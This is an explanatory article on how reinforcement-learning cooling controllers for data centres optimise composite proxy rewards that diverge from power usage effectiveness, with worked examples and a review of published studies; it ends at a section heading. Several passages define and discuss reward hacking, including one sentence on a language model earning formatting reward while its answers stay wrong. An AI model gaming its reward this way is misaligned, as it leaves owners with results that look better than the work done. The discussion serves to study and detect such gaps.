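# Optimising a proxy reward instead of the intended metric in reinforcement-learning control

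## Rewards, penalties and power usage effectiveness

In reinforcement-learning control, a program learns to run a machine or a building by trial and error. After each action it receives a numerical score, called the reward, and over many thousands of attempts it shifts towards actions that score higher. The plant's owners usually judge the program by something else, such as the electricity bill, the number of overheated servers or an efficiency ratio. The quantity they use is the intended metric, and a reward that differs from it is a proxy. A program can greatly increase its proxy reward while the intended metric improves only a little, stays the same or gets worse.

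Data centre cooling is a convenient setting for studying proxy rewards. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the fans, pumps and chillers that remove it use more electricity. Operators usually judge the result by power usage effectiveness (PUE), a simple ratio with a published definition, but researchers usually train cooling controllers on a reward that adds together quantities in different units, such as kilowatts and degrees.

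### A cooling controller as a learning agent

A controller for one hall of servers might read the air temperature at the racks, the weather outside, the servers' electrical load and the current fan speed every five minutes. These readings make up the state. The controller then sets the temperature of the air that the cooling units supply and the speed of the fans that push it, and these settings are its action. Five minutes later, it receives new readings and a reward. The controller is the agent, and its environment includes the racks, the chillers, the weather and even the sensors. The policy is the rule that determines the action from each state, and training consists of changing the policy.

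Such an agent usually chooses targets, or setpoints, for simpler controllers to reach, and seldom moves a valve itself. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives a similar example, in which an agent picks the target temperature and stirring rate for a vat of bacteria and leaves simpler control loops to reach them. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) treats choosing setpoints as one of four points at which learning can attach to a heating, ventilation and air-conditioning (HVAC) plant. This approach requires little of the plant beyond a setpoint that the agent can write to. In *DCcluster-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for data centres spread over several regions, the cooling agent can only lower the air setpoint by 1 °C, leave it unchanged or raise it by 1 °C.

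The agent's objective is the discounted return, a sum of all future rewards in which later ones count for less:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that only the immediate reward matters when γ is 0, and that the agent becomes more far-sighted as γ approaches 1. For a controller that acts every five minutes with a γ of 0.99, delaying a reward by one hour leaves it with 89% of its weight, and delaying it by eight hours leaves about 38%. Cooling needs some of this foresight because slowing the fans cuts the power draw at once, while the racks may take many minutes to warm. An agent with γ at 0 would count the immediate power saving but ignore the heat that followed.

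The state can include dozens of readings and the action can include several settings, but the reward is always a single number. A designer writes the reward formula, and the agent cannot change it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises designers to reward what they want done and leave out their ideas about how to do it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them but lose the game.

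### The composite reward

The owner of a cooling plant wants several things at once, and the designer has one number to put them in. The usual answer is to add them up, each with a weight:

r = −w_E · E − Σ w_i · v_i

Here E is the energy used during the time step. Each v_i measures one kind of violation, such as the number of degrees by which a rack exceeds its limit, and is zero when there is no violation. The weights w_E and w_i set how much energy use and each violation reduce the reward. The signs are negative because the agent maximises the reward, so the best possible reward is zero. This sum is a composite reward, and each weighted violation in it is a penalty term.

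*Sinergym* (Campoy-Nieves, Manjavacas and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source simulator whose default reward combines power demand with the distance of the indoor temperature from a permitted band, which is the most common form of the formula for buildings. The data centre controller in *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) follows the same pattern. Its power term is HVAC demand as a fraction of a fixed maximum. Its temperature term is the total number of degrees by which two server zones fall outside a band of 20 to 26 °C, also divided by a constant. Both terms have a weight of 0.5, but a further coefficient multiplies the power term by 1 and the temperature term by 0.005. Working out how many kilowatts carry the same penalty as one degree of overheating requires all of these constants, including the two used for scaling.

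In a hypothetical example, the reward subtracts 0.01 for each kilowatt of cooling and 1 for each degree above the temperature limit. A step with 350 kW of cooling and one zone 2 °C above the limit scores −3.5 − 2 = −5.5. A step with 550 kW of cooling and no overheating also scores −5.5. The reward therefore gives the agent no incentive to choose one over the other, and an engineer who watches only the total during training cannot tell them apart. Sinergym also provides the separate terms, so its users can check them.

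The first reason to add penalties is safety. An agent rewarded only for saving energy will learn to switch the cooling off. *ADAPT* (2026), which trains controllers on Sinergym's data centre model, justifies its temperature term on the grounds that equipment reliability depends on strict thermal conditions.

A penalty for abrupt changes can also reduce equipment wear, because it discourages the controller from starting and stopping a compressor every few minutes. *ADAPT* includes a smoothness penalty, though its stated purpose is better and physically plausible control. The robot arm in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* similarly receives a small penalty for jerky motion.

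Designers also add terms to make the reward easier to learn from. In many plants, a protective layer beneath the agent corrects any command outside the permitted range. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe an energy storage system in which such a layer kept the equipment within its limits but gave the agent too little feedback during training. The designers therefore added penalties to the reward so that the agent received feedback more often.

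*DCcluster-Opt* has a term that seems to belong to this last group. Its example reward penalises total power and, optionally, rack return air above a safe threshold such as 27 °C. It also subtracts a small amount whenever the setpoint comes too close to either end of its range. A setpoint near the end of its range does no harm in itself, so the term is a hint about how to behave, of the kind the textbook rule would leave out. It may well help training, but it also lets an agent gain reward by keeping the setpoint away from the ends of its range, without saving any power or cooling any rack.

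### Soft and hard constraints

A penalty turns a requirement into a soft constraint, which the agent can break but loses reward for breaking. A hard constraint is a requirement that no permitted action can break. *DCcluster-Opt* has both. Its penalty for hot return air is a soft constraint. The software also imposes a hard constraint on the setpoint by clipping any value outside the allowed range, for example below 18 °C or above 27 °C, before it reaches the cooling unit.

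The hard limit in that design covers only the setpoint. If server load rises suddenly, the air behind the servers can exceed 27 °C whatever the setpoint, and then only the penalty applies. A larger penalty does not change this. Sinergym offers a version of its reward in which the penalty grows exponentially outside the permitted band, but the agent can still leave the band by accepting the penalty. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues report that penalties in the reward give no hard guarantee of safety at each decision.

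### Power usage effectiveness

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, both measured over the same continuous 12 months. A site that used energy only for computing would have a PUE of 1.0. The industry group The Green Grid introduced the metric in 2007, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators* (2025) now provides the formal definition.

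Suppose a facility draws a steady 1,000 kW for computing, 350 kW for cooling and 80 kW for everything else. Since the load is steady, power can stand in for energy:

PUE = (1,000 + 350 + 80) / 1,000 = 1.43

This is a fairly ordinary site. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an average power usage effectiveness of 1.52 across 644 operator responses. The average for the respondents' largest sites was 1.45, and new buildings routinely reach 1.3 or lower where the design and climate allow cooling with outside air or evaporation.

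A cooling agent can substantially change only the 350 kW used for cooling. It can barely affect the 80 kW, which consists of losses in transformers and backup power supplies, along with lighting, lifts and security systems. The 1,000 kW depends mainly on what the servers have to compute, though it also includes fans inside the racks, which ISO/IEC count as computing equipment and which may speed up in warmer air. Even if the agent could cool the building without using any energy, PUE would fall only from 1.43 to 1.08. In practice the possible reduction is smaller, since moving heat out of a building takes some energy in almost any weather.

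PUE is measured over 12 months, so ISO/IEC call a figure from a week's trial an interim PUE, and a cold week will make that figure look better. ISO/IEC also rule out using PUE to compare different data centres, because climate, server use and backup equipment all affect it. Donnellan and colleagues consider it best suited to tracking a single site over time, or general trends in large samples. It therefore works reasonably well for an owner comparing a new controller with the old one at the same site, although PUE is itself only a proxy for efficiency.

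Power usage effectiveness (PUE) would make a poor reward on its own, because a yearly ratio gives no feedback on what the agent did five minutes ago. A designer could compute the ratio at every step, but it would still not account for temperature, and an agent that switched the cooling off would achieve an excellent PUE of 1.08 until the servers overheated. The designer therefore adds penalties, which make the reward differ from PUE even before training begins.

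### Three ways for reward and metric to part

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people make the measure their target. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, trace the law to a 1975 work by the British economist Goodhart. They mention universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and climb the rankings. A low admission rate had been a fair sign of a good university until universities began to aim for it.

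People tend to apply Goodhart's law and the term "reward hacking" to any disappointing result from a proxy. The example facility makes the different cases easy to distinguish. Suppose PUE was 1.43 before training, and training raises the composite reward by 40%.

- PUE falls to 1.41. The metric has improved, by much less than the reward would suggest.
- PUE stays at 1.43. The agent has earned its extra reward somewhere else, perhaps by keeping the racks inside their temperature band more often.
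- PUE rises to 1.46. The agent has gained reward and made the metric worse.

Only the rise to 1.46 can be reward hacking in the strict sense. The true reward is the intended metric expressed as a reward. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. A change that raises the proxy but leaves the true reward unchanged does not count. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) speak of reward hacking when the trained policy earns less true reward than a base policy, and add that a mediocre result need not be hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also requires a strict decrease in true reward. Wahi (2026), writing about language models in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses a looser definition, in which an exploit may raise the proxy and leave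 the quality of the work unchanged.

The strict definitions can also disagree with each other. For a cooling agent, the natural base policy is the fixed setpoints it replaces. The default controller in Sinergym's data centre model, for example, always heats to 20 °C and cools to 23 °C. Suppose fixed setpoints give a PUE of 1.43, and the agent reaches 1.38 halfway through training but then drifts back to 1.41 while its reward keeps climbing. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the drift is enough to show that the reward is hackable with respect to PUE. Laidlaw and colleagues would not count the finished controller as a case of reward hacking, because 1.41 is still better than the base policy's 1.43.

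Even a rise in PUE to 1.46 may not be reward hacking. If the racks were running too hot under the old controller, and the owner wanted that fixed as much as a lower PUE, then the extra electricity served one of the owner's goals, and PUE was only part of the true objective.

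## How the reward can improve far more than PUE

The reward can rise a lot while PUE barely changes, even when the agent and sensors are working properly, because the reward is a sum. A point gained from fewer hot racks adds as much to it as a point gained from using less electricity, but only the change in electricity use affects PUE.

### Splitting a gain by term

Since the composite reward is a weighted sum, any change in it is the sum of the weighted changes in its terms:

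ΔR = −w_E · ΔE − Σ w_i · Δv_i

Here ΔR is the difference in average reward per step between two controllers, and ΔE and Δv_i are the differences in energy use and in each violation. Dividing the energy part by the total gives the share of the gain that comes from energy:

s_E = −w_E · ΔE / ΔR

Consider again the facility with a PUE of 1.43, which draws 1,000 kW for computing, 350 kW for cooling and 80 kW for everything else. Suppose the designer trains an agent on this reward, averaged over many time steps:

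R = −(cooling power / 350 kW) − 5 · (share of steps in violation)

A rack overheats in 20% of steps under the old controller but in only 0.6% under the trained agent, which also uses 3% less cooling power.

| | Old controller | Trained agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling term | −1.00 | −0.97 | 0.03 |
| Violation term | −1.00 | −0.03 | 0.97 |
| Total reward | −2.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| PUE | 1.43 | 1.42 | |

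The total penalty has halved, but lower energy use accounts for only 3% of that reduction. Cooling power has fallen by 10.5 kW, which is 0.7% of the site's electricity.

Both terms started at −1.00, but the agent could remove nearly all of the violation penalty and very little of the energy penalty. Even a 20% cut in cooling power, to 280 kW, would add only 0.20 to the reward and lower PUE to 1.36. If the agent also eliminated all violations, the reward would rise from −2.00 to −0.80, with only a sixth of that gain coming from energy. At this facility, each 1% cut in cooling power lowers PUE by 0.0035, regardless of how the reward is defined.

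Before blaming an agent's reward for small savings, it helps to measure how much energy the agent could possibly save. Li and Zhang (2026) did this in *Quantifying the Energy Floor* by holding both of the agent's setpoints at their lowest values for a whole summer day in a simulated California office building. Energy still cost $35.51, almost all of it for fans and pumps that ran continuously. The building's usual schedule cost $41.27, so an agent controlling only those two setpoints could save at most 14%. Their standard agent reduced the cost to $37.18, and changing its reward weights, planning horizon and inputs moved that figure by less than 1%.

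### When energy's share is negative

Published results are sometimes detailed enough to calculate energy's share. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves et al., 2024) gives the average reward, power and time in violation for several controllers of Sinergym's simulated data centre. The rule-based controller almost never left the permitted temperature band, so nearly all of its penalty came from energy. Dividing that penalty by the controller's power gives the energy coefficient, 0.00005 per watt.

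In the coolest of the three climates, a controller that picked setpoints at random received a reward of −0.879. An agent trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, received −0.406. This penalty was 54% smaller, but the agent drew 8,036 W, compared with 7,272 W for the random controller. Fewer violations added about 0.51 to the reward and the extra power subtracted about 0.04, so energy accounted for roughly −8% of the gain.

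An agent starts training with more or less random actions, so a training curve for this agent would show roughly the same rise and look like a success. The rule-based controller did better than the agent on both measures, scoring −0.331 and drawing 6,620 W.

The reward can also understate a saving. An agent trained with TD3, another learning algorithm, used 5.5% less power than the rules in the same climate, but its reward of −0.326 was only 1.5% better. The agent spent 30% of the time outside the temperature band, and the penalties for that cancelled most of the reward it gained by saving energy.

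Reward and energy use track each other more closely when violations are rare. When Campoy-Nieves and colleagues tuned a PPO agent on the data centre model, the average temperature deviation was below 0.005 °C before and after. The tuned agent's reward was 1.5% better and its power demand was 1.2% lower. Based on the weights they report, lower energy use accounted for about three quarters of the reward gain.

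### What a percentage gain in reward means

A percentage improvement in reward, such as 50%, depends on how the designer wrote the formula as well as on how the plant performs. Suppose the designer adds 3 to the example reward at every step to make the scores positive. The old controller then scores 1.00 and the agent 2.00, a 100% improvement. Subtracting 8 instead gives −10.00 and −9.00, a 10% improvement. Neither change affects which policy is best, as long as every run has the same length.

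Multiplying the whole reward by ten turns a gain of 1 point into a gain of 10 but doesn't change the percentage improvement. Rescaling a single term changes the percentage as well. If the designer divides cooling power by the plant's maximum of, say, 700 kW, the scores become −1.50 and −0.515, a 66% improvement from the same behaviour. Using that divisor also halves the weight on energy, so an agent trained on the new formula might behave differently.

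Some rewards have a meaningful zero. In *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (2026), a competition for building controllers, a reward of zero means perfect comfort with no energy use and no carbon emissions. In the example, zero means no cooling power and no overheating. Halving the penalty therefore takes the agent halfway to an ideal, but the penalty combines kilowatts and hot racks in proportions the designer chose.

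The weather also affects the reward. Manjavacas and colleagues' rule-based controller scored −1.282 in Arizona and −0.331 in Washington State, with almost no violations in either place. Its reward was 74% better in Washington because the plant needed less electricity there. They therefore warn against treating differences in reward between climates as differences in how well a controller works.

### Normalisation, clipping, discounting and averages

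Designers usually divide each term by a constant so that the terms have similar sizes. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark with thousands of simulated buildings, bases these constants on the building type and the results of a baseline policy, so that one energy weight can be used for many buildings. Similarly, the 350 kW in the example makes the two terms equal under the old controller, but it does not reflect how far each term can fall.

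Many training methods normalise again after adding the terms. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on a system that turns music into computer programs, points out that the most variable term can then dominate learning even if the designer gave the others substantial weight. In the example, the violation term is 0 at most steps and −5 at the rest, which gives it a standard deviation of 2 under the old controller. The cooling term might vary by a few tenths. The agent would therefore learn mostly from the violation term, although the two terms have the same average. *Decomposer* avoids the problem by normalising each term separately before adding them.

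Clipping, which replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit, can remove the energy signal altogether. A generated data centre reward in *DCoPilot* (2026) multiplies total power by a weight of 0.5, divides it by 100,000 and clips the final reward to between −1 and 1. If someone used this formula unchanged at the example facility, with power in watts, the power term would be about −7 and the agent would receive −1 at every step whatever it did. With a smaller mismatch in scale, clipping might affect only the hottest afternoons, when energy savings would lower PUE without raising the reward.

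Discounting gives less weight to energy used later, while PUE weights every kilowatt-hour in the year equally. With a discount factor of 0.99 and five-minute steps, an agent can raise its return by delaying some cooling by an hour, even if it then takes 12% more electricity.

The discount factor is also easy to get wrong. Li and Zhang found that their simulator multiplied the algorithm's factor of 0.99 by another of 0.9, which shortened the agent's planning horizon from 8.3 hours to 46 minutes. Correcting this hardly changed the cost under the default weights. With more weight on comfort, however, the agent used its longer horizon to preheat the building, and the cost rose by 3.6%.

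Averaging ratios also introduces error, because PUE is total energy divided by total computing energy. Suppose a site draws 500 kW for computing and 250 kW for everything else during a 12-hour night, and 1,500 kW and 450 kW during a 12-hour day. The two ratios are 1.50 and 1.30, with a mean of 1.40, but the true PUE over the full 24 hours is 2,700/2,000 = 1.35. An agent rewarded for lowering the mean ratio could use 20 kW less at night and 30 kW more by day. The mean would improve to 1.39, while the actual PUE would rise to 1.355.

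### The order in which an agent learns the terms

Much of the early improvement in a training curve can come from a reward term that the owner barely cares about. *OpenG2G* (Chung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. It presents a simulator in which AI data centres help keep the local electricity grid within its voltage limits. The agent adjusts the batch size, the number of requests that a language model handles together. Larger batches draw more power, so the agent can increase the batch size when the voltage is too high and reduce it when the voltage is too low.

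The PPO agent's reward had four terms: a bonus for throughput, and penalties for voltages outside the limits, slow responses and changes in batch size. On the smallest of the three test grids, doubling or halving one model's batch size incurred a penalty of 0.5, as did a voltage one percentage point beyond the limit at a single point on the grid. The throughput bonus was at most 0.05 per model in each one-second step.

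An untrained agent changes batch sizes mostly at random, so the switching penalty was the largest negative term at the start of training on all three grids. PPO quickly removed most of it. The other terms showed the agent trading throughput against voltage and response time only after that. The total reward would have risen steeply in the first phase, when the agent was mainly learning not to change batch sizes. The breakdown covers one representative run per grid, but the pattern was the same on each.

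Over 50 test scenarios on the smallest grid, the finished agents cut the total voltage violation by 92% compared with fixed batch sizes, while throughput fell by 16%. Chung and colleagues could report this because they measured the outcomes separately from the reward. Their violation metric adds up how far and for how long the voltage is outside its limits, whereas the reward squares the distance. A 10-second excursion counts the same in the metric as one a tenth of the size lasting 100 seconds, but it lowers the reward by ten times as much.

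The separate metric also helped the researchers choose which version of the agent to keep. In one set of runs, the training curve showed the voltage penalty settling at a low level after about 1 million steps and staying there, but performance on the test scenarios was best at around 1.5 million steps and was worse by the end.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models. The formatting reward rose while accuracy stayed flat, because the total reward was a sum and the model could receive the formatting part even when its answer was wrong.

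### Logging the terms and the metric separately

The practical check is to record every reward term and the intended metric separately for both the old and new controllers. For a cooling plant, the log would include cooling energy, the share of steps in violation, the average number of degrees above the limit, the number of setpoint changes, and the weighted contribution of each to the reward. It would also include PUE and the two energy totals used to calculate it. The average deviation matters because, as Campoy-Nieves and colleagues point out, a long period slightly outside the band is often preferable to a short but severe violation.

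Little of this requires new tools. Sinergym already separates the reward terms. For code that returns only the total, *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite the reward function to return each term. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid-cooled data centres, evaluates agents on cooling-tower power use and the percentage of time that server temperatures stay within bounds.

Reporting each metric separately shows when some improve more than others. In the office simulation of *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model*, the proposed controller used 11% less energy than a PPO agent. It also reduced the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants by 43% and fluctuation in the fan settings by 30%. A single reward figure would not have shown that energy improved least.

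Both controllers need to run under the same weather and computing load. If the load at the example facility rises by 10%, cooling power rises in proportion and the other 80 kW stays fixed, PUE falls by about 0.007 with no change of controller, which is roughly 70% of the trained agent's improvement. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by testing every controller on the same simulated house, with identical weather, occupancy and temperature limits. A run with every setting at its minimum, as Li and Zhang recommend, is also useful because it shows how much energy was available to save.

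Separate logs also let an owner change the weights after the runs have finished. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, re-scored finished runs with less weight on comfort, without running the simulations again. For a learning agent, re-scoring shows which existing policy best suits the new weights, but not what the agent would have learned by training on them.

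### When the gap is a fault

A small change in PUE may be what the designer wanted. The example site was overheating its racks a fifth of the time, and an owner who wanted to stop that got a good result. The gap between the gain in reward and the change in PUE is a fault if the agent earned its reward from something the owner does not value, such as keeping setpoints away from the ends of their range, or if the added safety used more energy than it justified.

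The example does not show how much extra energy it takes to prevent overheating, because the agent improved both terms. To measure this, the designer could train a second agent with a smaller penalty, so that it overheats racks as often as the old controller did. If this agent cut cooling power by 12%, to 308 kW, PUE would fall to 1.39. The first agent would then be using 31.5 kW more to reduce violations from 20% of steps to 0.6%, or about 1.6 kW per percentage point. Under the reward's weights, each percentage point is equivalent to 17.5 kW, so the first agent would score higher. The owner would still have to decide whether fewer hot racks justify using about 276,000 kWh more a year.

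Avoiding the last few violations can take far more energy per violation than the average. Liebeskind and colleagues trained controllers with twelve different penalty weights and found that the energy needed to avoid one more kelvin-hour of violation (one degree outside the band for one hour) grew about a hundredfold at the higher weights. In the example, cutting violations from 20% of steps to 2% might take little power, while the final 1.4 percentage points could account for most of the 31.5 kW.

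The old controller also needs checking, because violations in 20% of steps may simply mean that its rules are badly tuned. The rule-based controller tested by Manjavacas and colleagues kept violations to 0.003% of the time by moving its setpoints one degree at a time. Suppose an engineer retunes the old controller and removes every violation by raising cooling power to 360 kW. The retuned controller scores −1.03, so the agent's lead in reward shrinks from 1.00 to 0.03, while the agent's saving in cooling power grows from 10.5 kW to 20.5 kW.

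## What data centre cooling agents are rewarded for and what they save

Published savings for data centre cooling range from about 3% to 40%, but some are percentages of a site's whole electricity use, some of its cooling energy and some only of the energy used by the fans in a server room. The agents' rewards also differ. Only one of the agents below trained directly on power usage effectiveness (PUE), and the reward for the best-documented agent in a working data centre did not include measured energy.

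### Training on PUE and on total power

Li, Wen and colleagues (2017), in *Transforming Cooling Optimization for Green Data Center via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put PUE itself into the objective and calculated it for every six-minute step. Their agent minimised

PUE + 0.01 · ln(1 + exp(T₁ − 29)) + 0.01 · ln(1 + exp(T₂ − 29))

where T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures, in °C, of the air leaving the servers in two rooms. The logarithmic expression, known as softplus, is a smooth penalty. It is close to zero well below 29 °C and grows by almost 1 per degree well above it. With the weight of 0.01, each further degree of overheating in a room therefore costs about as much as an increase of 0.01 in PUE.

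Li and colleagues trained an agent to choose five temperature setpoints in a building in Singapore, simulated with EnergyPlus. The agent learned from data that a random controller had generated. They designed it to ignore future rewards because they reasoned that weather and workload determine how the state changes. Average PUE was 1.376 under the baseline, EnergyPlus's built-in controller, and 1.333 under the agent.

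Li and colleagues report this as a cooling saving of about 11%. That figure matches the reduction of 0.043 divided by 0.376, so "cooling" here includes all electricity not used for computing. The saving is about 3% of the site's total electricity.

A second version of the agent, which also received readings from the previous two steps, shows the effect of the small penalty for overheating. It lowered PUE further, to 1.307, but the peak temperature in one room averaged 33.3 °C, more than 4 °C above the threshold. Li and colleagues considered this version unstable. They also tested their method on records from Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre and estimated that it would save about 15% on cooling, but the agent never controlled that plant.

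Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization*, left PUE out and used total electrical power. With power P in watts, their reward was

r = Σ exp(−0.5 · (T − 23.5)²) − 0.1 · Σ d − P / 100,000

The sums run over two rooms, and d is how many degrees a room is outside the band of 23 to 24 °C. The first part is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) bonus that peaks at 1 when a room is at exactly 23.5 °C. A few degrees away the bonus is almost flat, so it would give an agent little indication of which way to change the temperature. The second part, a trapezoid-shaped penalty, keeps growing as the temperature gets further from the band, which gives the agent a reason to return to it.

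This bonus makes the reward sensitive to small changes in temperature. If the room drifts from 23.5 to 24.5 °C, the agent loses 0.44 of reward, as much as it would lose by using another 44 kW. That is about a third of the site's average power under the baseline. Even a drift to 24 °C, which is still inside the band, lowers the reward by as much as using another 12 kW. Moriyama and colleagues mention the comfort of human workers as one consideration in choosing these values, but an owner who cared only about PUE and safe servers would have little need for such precise temperature control.

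The agent still cut average total power by 22% across five US climates, from 126.2 kW to 98.3 kW, and kept the rooms between 22 and 25 °C for 99.6% of the time. An agent trained only on San Francisco's weather saved 19%, but kept its rooms in that range only 88% of the time.

If computing power did not change, PUE also fell by 22%. PUE cannot be lower than 1, so the built-in controller's PUE must then have been at least 1.28.

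Both studies used the same example building, with rooms of about 232 and 259 m², and compared their agents with EnergyPlus's own controller. One agent saved 3% of the site's electricity and the other 22%. The different rewards are only one possible reason for this gap. The climates also differed, and Moriyama and colleagues let their agent set the airflow in each room as well as the temperatures.

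### Google's 40% and live trials of fan control

Evans and Gao reported in 2016 that neural-network recommendations had cut Google's cooling energy by 40%. This is the best-known figure in the field, but it does not come from a published reward. Research accelerated after the report, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026). Li and colleagues objected a year after the report that Google had disclosed no detailed method or evaluation. Jadhav and Liu write that Lazic and colleagues also criticised the claim in 2018 for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

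Lazic and colleagues reported a 17.9% cost reduction in Google's data centres using model-predictive control, which repeatedly uses a model of the plant to plan a short way ahead and carries out the first part of the plan. Jadhav and Liu call this result rigorously documented.

How much a 40% cut in cooling energy lowers PUE depends on how much energy a site uses for cooling relative to computing. At the example facility, which uses 350 kW for cooling, the cut would lower PUE by 0.14, from 1.43 to 1.29. At a site that uses only 100 kW for cooling with the same computing load, it would lower PUE by 0.04.

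Later live trials focused on fans. In 2021, Meta began a pilot in which an agent set the volume of air supplied to the servers in one of its data centre regions. The previous controller had set this volume using a simple formula based on server load, air temperature and pressure. The agent trained in a physics-based simulator, where it started from recorded states, tried different actions and learned from those with the best rewards.

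In its 2024 account, Meta describes the reward only as energy or water efficiency and gives no formula. Its simulator also predicted temperature and pressure, which Meta wanted to keep within limits. Fan energy fell by 20% on average and water use by 4%, while temperatures stayed within specification. Meta does not report what share of the site's energy the fans used, so the fan saving cannot be converted directly into a change in PUE.

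Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, provide much more detail. Their agent controlled air-cooling units in two server rooms of a large commercial data centre in China. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from existing records without experimenting on the plant. Here the records covered 20 months in one room and 15 months in the other. The agent set each unit's fan speed and the opening of its chilled-water valve, and its reward was

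r = r₀ − β₁ · Σ f³ − β₂ · Σ softplus(T_aisle − limit) − β₃ · Σ o − β₄ · Σ softplus(T_supply − limit)

Here f is fan speed and o is valve opening. T_aisle is the air temperature in the cold aisles, where servers draw in air, and T_supply is the temperature of the air leaving each cooling unit. Fan power grows with the cube of fan speed, so f³ is a proxy for fan energy. The valve term is a rougher proxy for the energy the water system uses elsewhere in the building.

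Zhan and colleagues set each weight to 1 divided by that term's average in the historical records, so each of the four weighted terms averaged 1. Fan energy therefore accounted for a quarter of the average penalty. If an agent cut fan energy by 20% and changed nothing else, the total penalty would fall by only 5%. The percentage change in the reward would be even less informative, because it also depends on the constant r₀, which is there only to keep the reward positive.

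The scaling also magnifies the temperature penalties, because softplus is small but never zero below the limit and is divided by its historical average. If the aisles usually sit 3 °C below their limit, where the scaled penalty is 1, warming them by 1 °C would raise it to 2.6, although they would still be 2 °C below the limit. This reward therefore encourages an agent to keep the aisles cooler than the rules require. In a 48-hour comparison, the trained agent did slightly lower the cold-aisle temperature while using less fan energy, so slower fans and warmer aisles might have saved more.

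Zhan and colleagues observed no temperature violations in more than 2,000 hours of operation. They reported that the agent saved 14–21% of energy compared with the units' standard feedback controllers, which adjust each unit according to its own sensors. The metric was the cooling units' energy divided by the servers' energy, which fell from about 4.4% to 3.4% in the first room and from 6.0% to 4.9% in the second.

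The 21% saving comes from a single day in November when the agent controlled all 11 units in the first room. In a six-day run in September, when it controlled six units, the agent saved 16%. The baseline figures date from May, but the ratio also fell clearly when the agent took over from the old controllers in the autumn.

The metric leaves out the chillers and pumps, so it would miss any energy use that moved to the water system. The agent could have caused such a shift, because it tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider. Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in the water temperature or the speed of the chilled-water pumps. This suggests that little energy use shifted, but a direct measurement of chiller power would be stronger evidence.

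### Rewards that cover the whole cooling plant

An agent whose reward covers the whole plant can use more energy in one machine to save a larger amount in another. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained agents to minimise the total energy of the air handlers, pumps, chillers and cooling towers. The reward penalised air entering the servers outside 18 to 27 °C or 30 to 60% relative humidity. They describe the reward in words but do not give its weights.

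One agent set only the air handlers' air temperature and fan speed, and saved 3.08% compared with a rule-based controller that followed industry standards. Another could also set the chilled water temperature and saved 4.09%. It chose colder water, which made the chillers use more power but let the plant pump less water, so total consumption fell. Both agents met the temperature and humidity limits throughout.

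These savings come from a digital twin, a simulation that Zhang and colleagues calibrated against a real data centre. Its average error in predicting the plant's cooling power was 1.86%, which is large compared with a saving of 3%. Some of that error cancels out because all the controllers ran in the same simulation, but only a trial on the real plant could confirm the saving.

Savings in other simulations are similar. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier agent for a tropical data centre that saved 5.5% at part load and 3% at full load.

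Larger savings often depend on a wasteful baseline. Jadhav and Liu optimised the cooling of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, using a physics model and a conventional optimisation method instead of a learning agent. With realistic limits on how quickly pumps and temperatures could change, their method reduced modelled cooling energy by 27.8%. Frontier's pumps had been running at fixed speeds, moving about 200 kg of water per second in winter and 350 to 400 kg in summer. The median flow was 1.5 times the minimum needed to keep the equipment safe. Pump power grows with roughly the cube of the flow, so pumping 1.5 times as much water takes about 3.4 times the power.

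### The savings converted into PUE

The reduction in PUE equals the percentage saving multiplied by the energy use it is measured against, divided by computing energy. Some of the studies give enough data to calculate this.

| Study | Reported saving | What the percentage refers to | Reduction in PUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 11% | All energy except computing | 0.043 |
| Moriyama and colleagues | 22% | The whole site | At least 0.28, if computing power was unchanged |
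| Zhan and colleagues | 20–21% | Air-cooling units in each room | About 0.01 |
| Jadhav and Liu | 27.8% | Frontier's pumps and cooling-tower fans | 0.005–0.009 |

Frontier's pumps and tower fans together averaged around 230 kW, while its computing load varied between about 7 and 12 MW. The pumps and fans therefore added only 0.02 to 0.03 to PUE, depending on the load. Cutting their energy use by more than a quarter lowers PUE by less than 0.01.

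Zhan and colleagues' saving is close to that in the invented example, where halving the penalty lowered PUE from 1.43 to 1.42. If their 21% had applied to all 350 kW of that facility's cooling, PUE would have fallen by 0.07. Zhang and colleagues' 3.08% does refer to the whole cooling plant. At the example facility it would lower PUE by 0.011, about the same as Zhan and colleagues' 21%.

Meta's 20% cut in fan energy would have lowered PUE by about 0.01 if its fans used 4 to 6% as much energy as its servers, as the cooling units did in the rooms Zhan and colleagues studied. But Meta cools its buildings with outside air, so its fans may use a different share.

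### A reward written by a language model

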